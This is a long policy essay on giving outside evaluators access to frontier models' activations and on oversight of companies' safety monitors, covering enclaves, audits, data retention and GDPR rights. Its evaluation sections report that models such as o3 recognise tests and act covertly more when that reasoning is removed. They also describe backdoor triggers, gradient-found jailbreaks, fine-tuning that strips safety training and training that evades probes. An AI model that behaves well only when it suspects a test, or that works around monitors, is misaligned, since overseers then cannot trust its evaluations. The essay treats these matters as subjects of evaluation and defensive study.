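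Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give them appropriate access, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists activations and gradients as examples of such access. As Charnock and colleagues read the Code, AL1 is the minimum, AL2 matches what the Code calls the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They point out that the Code does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. A signatory that withheld activations could therefore argue that its evaluators did not need them. The Code is more specific about time. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a signatory that gave evaluators a single week would need a good explanation.

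Two American states have passed laws on frontier models, but neither law gives outsiders access to internals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess each new model. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

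Developers in the United States can choose whether to give the federal government access to their models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine certain models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government could then have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It does not specify what level of access the government should have, and testing hacking ability would not normally require activations.

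The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could restrict AISI's access to American models, which likewise depends on the companies' agreement.

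## Whether outside evaluators should have white-box access

Many evaluators and academics want white-box access to frontier models, or at least permission to read activations. Developers worry about theft and leaks. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because evaluators can do most of what they want without a copy of the weights.

### What tests of outputs miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for wider access. Its first argument is that testers cannot try every possible input. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take 66 years. Testers therefore rely on their own ideas about which prompts matter, and they will probably never try the one phrase that triggers a backdoor. If they find no fault, that is weak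 evidence that the model has none.

Testing outputs also doesn't show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, an outsider cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. This is a good reason to give evaluators a version without filters, as several developers already do, but that is still black-box access.

White-box access has a clearer advantage in the search for attacks. Gradients show how each small change to a prompt would affect the reply, so a program can improve an attack step by step without guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. These prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. This is the best evidence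 in the paper, although it also shows that outsiders can sometimes find a closed model's faults by working on an open one.

Fine-tuning can expose abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. An evaluator who tests only the finished model may conclude that it cannot do something when it has only learned to refuse.

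Their argument about explanations is less convincing. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Outputs can provide examples of pandering or its absence, but the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander if no classifier could tell from its activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. However, a capable model's activations will almost always encode politics that a user has mentioned, and finding this information with a probe does not show that the model acts on it. The test could therefore occasionally clear a model of pandering, but it could not show that a model panders.

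Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the results of internal tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access. Activations are a poor substitute for this kind of information. For example, audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), makes the newer argument that a model could recognise a test, behave well during it, and behave differently afterwards. More black-box testing would not solve this, because the model might recognise the additional tests too.

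Apollo and OpenAI measured how speculation about being tested affects OpenAI's o3 by editing the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required more than ordinary black-box access, but not access to activations.

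Reading or editing a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns activations into text. It found signs that the model recognised a test but didn't say so at a rate of 6.5%, while the model said it recognised one at a rate of 0.8%.

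Nobody has an independent record of when the model was aware of being tested, so the 6.5% may include false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without such awareness, nearly half of the 6.5% would be false. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour increased. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it suggests that the models' behaviour partly depended on what the researchers suppressed.

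Anthropic's own staff did this work. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It proposes that if a company's internal tests used some form of access, its outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the company can show that they do not need it. Evaluators would receive activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. They could also use a version of the model with its test awareness turned down, if the company has one.

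Parity is a modest demand because the company has already built the tools. But under parity, a company that never examines its model's activations would not have to give evaluators any white-box access. A minimum standard would avoid rewarding such a company, and Apollo Research asks for one as well.

Apollo Research also claims that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it changes outputs. This may be true, but Min and colleagues showed that training can suppress both when an attacker trains against their detector.

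Evaluators would gain influence and business from wider access. Apollo says it works with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there. Developers have an interest in limiting access. Casper and colleagues note that a deeper audit could expose weak performance or poor risk management, which might damage a company's reputation and lead to legal liability.

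### Theft of the weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it indefinitely and train away its safeguards. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Google DeepMind staff (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), high-stakes evaluations used to require either evaluators to reveal their test questions or the developer to hand over its weights and risk its intellectual property.

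The second risk has a precedent. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone soon posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In their RUSI report, Hurel and colleagues cite the leak as an example of accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

Their report rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. It rates the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for sending ordinary queries, since a competitor can use the answers to train a copy. For jailbreaks, it rates queries as high risk and reading internals as medium. The ability to change internals is the most dangerous overall, because a malicious evaluator could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls.

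The report puts activations and weights in the same category, and it rates the risk of theft as high because someone could copy the weights directly. The rating is therefore a good argument against handing out copies of a model, as Meta did, but a poor guide to the risk of showing someone activations from one layer.

Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples do not involve evaluators. Google supported the project financially, yet Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

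### Leaks of trade secrets

An evaluator who doesn't have a model's weights might still be able to work some of them out. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could reveal the weights by sharing the products of weights and activations. For example, part of a network might multiply each of two inputs by a secret weight and add the results. If the inputs (1, 0) give 3 and the inputs (1, 1) give 5, the first weight must be 3 and the second must be 2.

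The same method works on longer lists. With 8,192 inputs, an observer would need 8,192 suitably varied examples, and three exchanges of 3,000 tokens could supply that many. But the observer must see both the inputs to a set of weights and the outputs. Activations from a single middle layer do not provide both, and a probe's final scores reveal far less. The developer can therefore reduce this risk by limiting which numbers it releases. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes.

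Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on what they learn at one to another, even unintentionally. Financial auditors face the same problem and deal with it through confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and rules on conflicts of interest, some of which regulators enforce. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be the greater risk. But they admit that without outside legal backing, a company might find it harder to enforce such rules on outside evaluators than on its own staff.

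### Leaks that would help attackers

Charnock and colleagues worry that outside evaluators who test a company's monitors could learn a classifier's weaknesses and ways to bypass it, and that this information could leak.

The danger of a leak depends on what is leaked. Anyone can use a list of successful jailbreaks immediately, and an evaluator can compile one with only black-box access. A stolen text classifier would let attackers test prompts in private until one passed. A stolen probe would be less useful, because running it requires activations from the model it was trained on. If that model is closed, the probe's weights are therefore among the safer things to share.

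Sharing access also helps the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two government institutes found vulnerabilities in the company's Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, and that Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its defences.

### Staff time and doubtful methods

A company that grants white-box access has to build the interface, vet the evaluators and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues expect this to strain companies, because few employees have experience of such work and those who do may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting standard procedures, so that the parties don't have to renegotiate every detail each time.

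Developers also doubt that outsiders can match their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. This is a fair point about activations in particular, since an evaluator with a week to study an unfamiliar model could easily spend all of it collecting data and choosing a layer. More time, documentation and the developer's existing probes may help that evaluator as much as access to more of the model.

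A more fundamental objection, and one with good grounds, is that methods for interpreting activations are not yet reliable. According to *Rogue AI agents*, deception probes in research by the UK's AISI did well at first but got worse on larger models and harder tasks. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

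Tools that translate activations into words may also misdescribe what a model is thinking. Anthropic trains its version to produce text from which a second network can reconstruct the original activation, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains. The text usually reads like a plausible account of the model's thoughts, but the training does not directly check whether the account is true.

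This objection is stronger against probes than against gradient-guided search or fine-tuning. When a search finds a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon, or fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, anyone can run the model and read the answer. A probe's result can't be checked this way, which is a good reason to use it only as a lead, as Barez and colleagues advise. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating false confidence, and a careless white-box audit could do so as easily as a black-box one.

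### An interface that returns only results

The simplest way to protect the weights is structured access, which keeps them on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe one version, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the evaluator a mock model that has the same format as the real one but contains nothing secret.
2. The evaluator writes the test and gets it working on the mock model.
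3. The developer checks that the code does not extract more than the two sides agreed.
4. The developer runs the code on the real model and sends back the results.

An evaluator could train a probe this way, search for attacks with gradients or fine-tune the model, if the interface supports these operations. The results can be much smaller than the model's weights. At two bytes per score or weight, probe scores for 1,000 exchanges take up 2 kilobytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. A dishonest evaluator would need 70 million such batches to smuggle out the weights in place of the scores.

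The evaluator has to trust the developer to run the right model and report the results honestly. The developer also sees the tests and could train its model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation, or the evaluator's independence, without protection against this.

OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface without seeing its weights, so part of the idea has worked on a major commercial model. No developer of a closed frontier model is publicly known to have let outsiders access activations through an interface.

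### Work on the developer's premises

Evaluators could instead travel to the developer and use a computer in a secure room. They could explore the model and follow up a surprising result within minutes, without submitting each new piece of code for approval. The developer could search anything the evaluators take with them. Charnock and colleagues list other precautions from industries that already do this, including escorts, background checks and a ban on connecting personal devices to wireless networks.

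Casper and colleagues offer the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. It employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites, which shows that outsiders can inspect very sensitive facilities. But nuclear inspectors work under agreements between states, which AI evaluators lack, and most AI evaluators visit at the company's invitation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favours on-site work but acknowledges that it is difficult to arrange across borders.

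Visiting evaluators still have to trust that the computer holds the model the company sells and that the company has not left anything out. They can test for omissions, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. That investigation is the closest precedent at a frontier developer, but it covered text, not activations.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer's chips. It keeps data encrypted or isolated so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. Before sending anything, each party gets from the hardware a signed fingerprint of the software loaded there, a check known as attestation. If the fingerprint matches the program everyone approved, the developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its test. The enclave releases only the agreed results, then erases the rest.

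OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent most of the rest writing, reviewing and approving the computation. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins. It also did not hide the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to keep secret.

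Google ran the first double-blind evaluation of a closed commercial model in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. Isaac and colleagues call the model "frontier class", but Google uses the name Flash-Lite for its small, inexpensive models. The evaluators examined only the model's outputs.

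Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has read a model's activations inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, so model size is no longer the obstacle. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave's encryption added about a third to the running time. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

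That figure leaves out most of the slowdown. To read activations, the software has to turn off a shortcut in which the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of operations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that, in one configuration, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the reading tools and 2.168 seconds with the enclave on as well. An evaluator who wants both would wait almost five times as long, though better software could reduce the delay. For a test that runs a few thousand prompts, the delay is only a nuisance.

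Nobody has yet publicly read the activations of a closed frontier model inside an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the enclave technology as ready for use. The missing part is an interface that gives evaluators useful signals without exposing the model's parameters. The paper includes a design for this interface but not a working version.

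An enclave replaces trust in the developer's staff with trust in the chip maker, the attestation service and the software, which can fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's review of an enclave system at Meta that found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded a configuration file after taking its own fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used the file to load harmful code while the fingerprint still looked correct.

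The evaluator must also trust the developer to supply the right model. A fingerprint can show which weights were inside the enclave, but the evaluator needs a matching fingerprint from the commercial service to know that customers get the same model.

### Encrypted computation

Some cryptographic methods do not depend on sealed hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs private. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model.

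In principle, an evaluator could use cryptographic methods to run almost any test while trusting the developer with very little, but in practice these methods require far too much computation. Tlaie and Farrell consider homomorphic encryption far from ready for large language models, and *Auditor in a box* warns that the overhead of multi-party computation can be prohibitive. The latter paper instead proposes that both sides share their confidential information with an AI model, which would report only the conclusion. The two sides would first have to agree on a model whose judgement they both trust.

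Linear probes may be an exception. The developer could run the model unencrypted, while the evaluator sends encrypted probe weights. The developer would multiply each encrypted weight by the matching activation and add up the results, and only the evaluator could decrypt the score. This takes a few thousand simple operations per token, compared with billions for the model itself, so it should be feasible even at frontier scale. The developer would still see the test prompts but would not learn what the probe looks for. The evaluator would have to trust the developer to use the real activations.

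### Access logs and expiring accounts

Ordinary security measures make each of these arrangements safer. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that switch off automatically, permissions limited to the task, and a record of who opened which files. Hurel and colleagues add hardware login keys and a security check on the evaluator's organisation before it gets access.

Attackers can exploit forgotten or stolen accounts. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and had used them to copy large amounts of data. Attackers could misuse an evaluator's account in a similar way, but they would have less time to do so if the account expired after 20 days.

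These measures don't give the evaluator any new abilities, and they work the same way for a model of any size. But they conflict with the evaluator's privacy, because the developer can see from a complete session log what the evaluator tested. To solve this, a third party could hold the detailed log and open it only if someone suspects a breach.

### A few vetted bodies or many

With protections like these, the remaining choice is how many outsiders to admit. Each one adds some risk of a leak. If every evaluator independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and 87% with 200. Five evaluators are also much easier to vet, train and supervise than 200.

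If a company gives access only to a small group of evaluators, those who depend on it for their next invitation may hesitate to criticise it. Casper and colleagues argue that academics without access will struggle to improve the methods, which matters when their reliability is in doubt. They also warn that early habits tend to become permanent, so today's limited audits could set the standard for later ones.

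A developer can open some kinds of access to more people than others, because leaked probe scores do little harm but leaked weights can never be recovered. It could reasonably offer many academics an interface that returns probe scores, let a few vetted organisations examine activations and gradients on site, and give nobody a copy of the weights. Academics could then find out whether deception probes work on the largest models, which they cannot learn from small open ones.

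Institutes in other countries also face a political obstacle. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The company's reasons were unconfirmed when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, but British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Singapore's part in the Google pilot a few weeks earlier shows that a foreign institute can test an American company's model without seeing its weights. But AISI had tested earlier Claude models without reported access to their weights, so better technical protection might not have changed Anthropic's decision.

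## Oversight of the companies that run the monitors

Outside evaluators can test how well a monitor works when they visit, but the company runs it every day. The company decides what counts as harmful and where to set the threshold. Its staff can read some of the flagged conversations, and it calculates the error rates it publishes. The 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's cascade, for instance, is Anthropic's own figure. Users can't check any of this, and if a monitor only logs its alarms, they can't tell that it exists.

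### How a company could repurpose a monitor

A probe can be trained for almost any concept that someone can label. If a company replaced the labels "harmful" and "harmless" with "supports the government" and "opposes the government", the same program would train a probe for political opinion. Probes need so little computation that the company could add a hundred of them without noticeably slowing the service.

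The activations a probe reads contain a good deal of information about the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text. The tool's descriptions included traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave clues to them.

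The model's guesses about a user can also be wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had guessed the user spoke Russian before the message mentioned vodka. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which probably explains the mistake. A probe for nationality could have recorded this baseless guess as a fact about the user.

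A substantial share of the tool's claims are false, so a single mention of an occupation is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found its claims more reliable when they concerned the general theme of a text or recurred over several tokens. A reader could also infer these traits from the conversation, so a text classifier could look for them too, though it would cost more to run.

Training data is also fairly easy to collect. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that takes a written description of a forbidden behaviour and generates training examples and detection rules. A monitor built this way, with no manual work, caught 97% of cases in samples from a benchmark of politically risky content. No major developer is publicly known to have used probes to profile its users' politics, but the technical barriers are low.

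### What companies keep and who can read it

A company can apply a new probe to old conversations by running the stored text through the model again. Its retention policy therefore determines how far back a repurposed monitor could reach.

For ordinary Claude subscribers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company can keep the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years and its scores for up to seven. Anthropic normally removes an unflagged conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. A false alarm could leave a score on record for five years after the text is gone, when nobody could check whether the score was correct.

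Anthropic publishes more detailed protections for businesses that previously had it store nothing. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps their prompts and replies on its most capable models for 30 days, or longer if a safety system flags them or the law requires it. By default, its staff cannot read them. When an alarm leads to a review, only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The log would expose a reviewer who looked up a competitor's conversations, if someone outside the review team reads it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for internal use, but Anthropic can withdraw the option.

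OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it to, or if it considers doing so reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. But OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, after notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

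OpenAI and Anthropic are developing systems that keep their staff from reading large customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across many conversations and report only the category and severity of an alert to OpenAI's staff. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send flags to the customer's staff.

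Neither of these systems is for individual subscribers. Both protect confidential data, but they make false alarms harder to count, because the AI company learns which alarms were mistaken only if its customers tell it. A wrongly flagged employee may also have to explain the conversation to their employer.

Anthropic may also train on a flagged conversation even if the user has opted out, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out*, a record of the company's terms from May 2026. One version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* says this may include training models for its safety team. If nobody corrects the labels first, the next classifier could learn to repeat false alarms.

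### Government demands for flagged data

Governments can demand any data a company has kept. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, government requests for content such as prompts and replies rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests from 2025. Its policy for governments limits disclosure to valid legal demands and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

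Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025. It provided data for both content requests, which covered eight accounts, and for 7 of the 20 requests for other data. It notifies affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. It reports US national security demands after a one-year delay and only as a range. For 2024 the range was 0 to 99, so the public cannot tell whether it received any.

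These figures don't show how many requests concerned flagged conversations. It is also unclear whether the companies would classify a monitor's score as content or non-content data. Anthropic's examples of non-content data are names, email addresses and other basic account information, while OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from content. US agencies may be able to get non-content data with a subpoena, whereas Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of a demand for content. If a score counted as non-content data, an agency might learn that a monitor had flagged someone for weapons research without meeting the requirements for reading the conversation.

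Keeping data only briefly limits what a government can obtain, but an agency seeking a legal order can ask a company to preserve data in the meantime. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts. Some flagged material also reaches the authorities without a request. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026.

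### What different controls would catch

Several controls could make misuse of a monitor harder to hide:

| Control | Problem it could catch | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of monitored categories | A category that users would object to, such as political opinion | An unlisted probe, or one that flags more than its name suggests |
| Limits on retention and human review | New uses of old conversations, and staff who browse out of curiosity | Profiling during the conversation itself |
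| Separate teams for setting thresholds and reviewing users | A team that raises the threshold to reduce its own workload, or calls doubtful alarms correct | An instruction from managers that both teams follow |
| Log of changes to probes, categories and thresholds | A monitor that gradually becomes stricter or covers more subjects | Changes that staff can make without creating an entry |
| False-alarm rates for different groups of users | A heavy burden on one profession or language that the average hides | Missed attacks |
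| Independent tests on real traffic | Counting mistakes, and error rates based on unusually easy examples | Changes after the test |

A list of categories and a change log would take little effort to provide, but both depend on the company being honest. Independent tests depend less on the company's honesty, so they are probably the most valuable of the six measures.

Estimating false-alarm rates for separate groups requires a lot of data. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, 100,000 harmless exchanges in Portuguese would produce about 50 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.04% and 0.07%. But 2,000 harmless exchanges with toxicologists would produce about one, which is too few to show whether toxicologists are wrongly flagged more often than other users.

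To test for unfair treatment, the company also has to know which group each user belongs to. Working out users' ethnicity or religion would create the kind of profile that oversight is meant to prevent. Grouping exchanges by language, subject and type of customer would avoid much of this problem and still show whether monitoring burdens security researchers or biologists.

### Whether readable rules make a monitor easier to audit

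Rozenfeld and colleagues propose a monitor that people can partly read. They first train a small network to recognise 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. They then combine the elements into rules. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

threaten AND taxation

In the experiments, the rule usually fires if both elements appear anywhere in the conversation. The operator can see which rule fired and which words triggered it, so a reviewer can check them when a user complains.

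Readable rules also help an auditor spot a category that is too broad. The rule against election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so an auditor can immediately see that it could flag an honest campaign leaflet. The rule against racist content requires both a reference to ethnic identity and a threat or hate speech. If someone deleted the second condition, the monitor would flag any writing about ethnicity, and anyone who compared the two versions would see the change. In a linear probe, a similar change would be hidden among thousands of weights.

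But each element is still a trained classifier, and its name does not guarantee what it detects. The element called "spreading hate speech" could respond to any angry passage about a minority, and an auditor would have to test it to find out. The auditor would also have to check that each readable rule matches its formula. In one example by Rozenfeld and colleagues, the readable rule refers to telling someone to "grant" something, but the formula uses the element for "provide/give", even though their list has a separate element for "grant/approve". This is probably a slip, but an auditor who read only the readable rule would have missed it.

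An auditor also can't learn much about false alarms by reading the rules. The researchers tested the monitor on harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 had written to resemble each kind of misuse, and its average false positive rate was close to zero. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse wrongly flagged 7%. But on ordinary conversations from two public collections, the rule-based monitor flagged 8.8% of one and 0.8% of the other. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the rules. Readable rules therefore make it easier to audit what a company is trying to detect, but an auditor still needs real traffic to measure how well the monitor works.

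Rozenfeld and colleagues present operators' ability to change the rules without retraining anything as an advantage. It also makes this kind of monitor easier to repurpose, so a reliable change log is particularly necessary.

### How an auditor could check the 0.05% figure

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor has more time and access and relies less on the company's word. The last column of this table applies the levels to a claim that a monitor refuses 0.05% of traffic.

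| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could say about the 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries with safety classifiers on or off, limited internal information | The system rarely refuses the auditor's own harmless prompts, but the traffic figure is the company's |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal documents, some logs, staff interviews | A recount of sampled records agrees with the figure |
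| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The rate has stayed near 0.05%, with no unexplained changes |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The figure would probably hold up even if the company tried to falsify it |

To check the claim properly, an auditor would need to see:

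1. **The definitions.** The company has to state whether it counts exchanges or sessions, which products it includes, and whether the monitor actually stopped replies or only scored them.
2. **The records.** If a random sample of a million exchanges contained 500 refusals, the true rate would lie between about 0.046% and 0.054%.
3. **The settings in use.** The auditor could send test exchanges through ordinary customer accounts, find them in the company's records and compare their scores with those from the audited copy. Missing exchanges would show that the records were incomplete, and different scores would suggest a different monitor.
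4. **The refused exchanges.** Independent reviewers would have to read a sample to estimate how many were harmless.
5. **The detection rate at the same threshold.** A low refusal rate is worth little if the monitor also misses most attacks.

The auditor should also check whether the company uses the monitor's scores to train the model, because such training can remove the signal a probe detects without removing the behaviour.

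An AAL-2 audit would probably be enough if the company is honest, because recounting refusals is simple. But the typical access Brundage and colleagues list for this level includes samples of training and testing logs and does not mention records of customer traffic, so an auditor would have to ask for those records specifically.

Even a correct audit can soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues call changes to a system after an audit "configuration drift", such as a relaxed filter threshold or a new safety classifier. They recommend that anything that changes quickly be checked continuously and automatically, and that conclusions expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also warn against judging a company by one well-behaved product. The 0.05% figure was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't be applied to Fable 5, which has much broader safeguards.

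In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year with enough investment, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. At any level, an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

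EU law already requires some audits. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this brings independent audits and data-access duties, but only for ChatGPT's search function. These requirements might not cover monitors on conversations that do not involve a search.

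### The rights of a wrongly flagged user

The Digital Services Act also gives users some ways to complain. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT as a whole, states that users can challenge certain moderation decisions through an internal complaints process, and it mentions out-of-court dispute settlement. The letter gives no error rates for OpenAI's automated tools and leaves the detailed data to separate files.

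The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which almost certainly includes a safety score attached to a named account. A wrongly flagged user can request a copy of the data under Article 15 and correction of inaccurate data under Article 16. In some circumstances, the user can also demand deletion under Article 17 or object to the processing under Article 21. If the company does not resolve the problem, the user can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court.

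In practice, the company may withhold details of its detection methods as trade secrets. The right to correction is also uncertain. If a probe gives a harmless conversation a score of 0.97, the record of that score is accurate, even though the suspicion it raised was wrong. The user would have a stronger case for correcting a note that wrongly said the account had broken the rules.

Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

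Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply to one refused reply, because the effect isn't significant enough, but it might apply to closing the account of a freelance programmer who depends on it for work. A decision would normally fall outside Article 22 if a person reviewed it carefully, but probably not if the reviewer approved every alarm without reading the conversation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. That case involved a credit agency and a separate lender, so the same reasoning may not cover a company that acts on its own monitor's scores.

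Article 9 of the GDPR puts tighter limits on data that reveals political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company that trained a probe to score its users' politics would need a specific legal exception, such as explicit consent. It is less clear whether the article covers activations that contain this information before anyone extracts it. If it does, it could apply to a large share of ordinary conversations.

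The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a wrongly blocked security firm cannot use these rights, although its employees may be able to. If the firm stores the monitoring data itself, the employees may have to ask the firm first.

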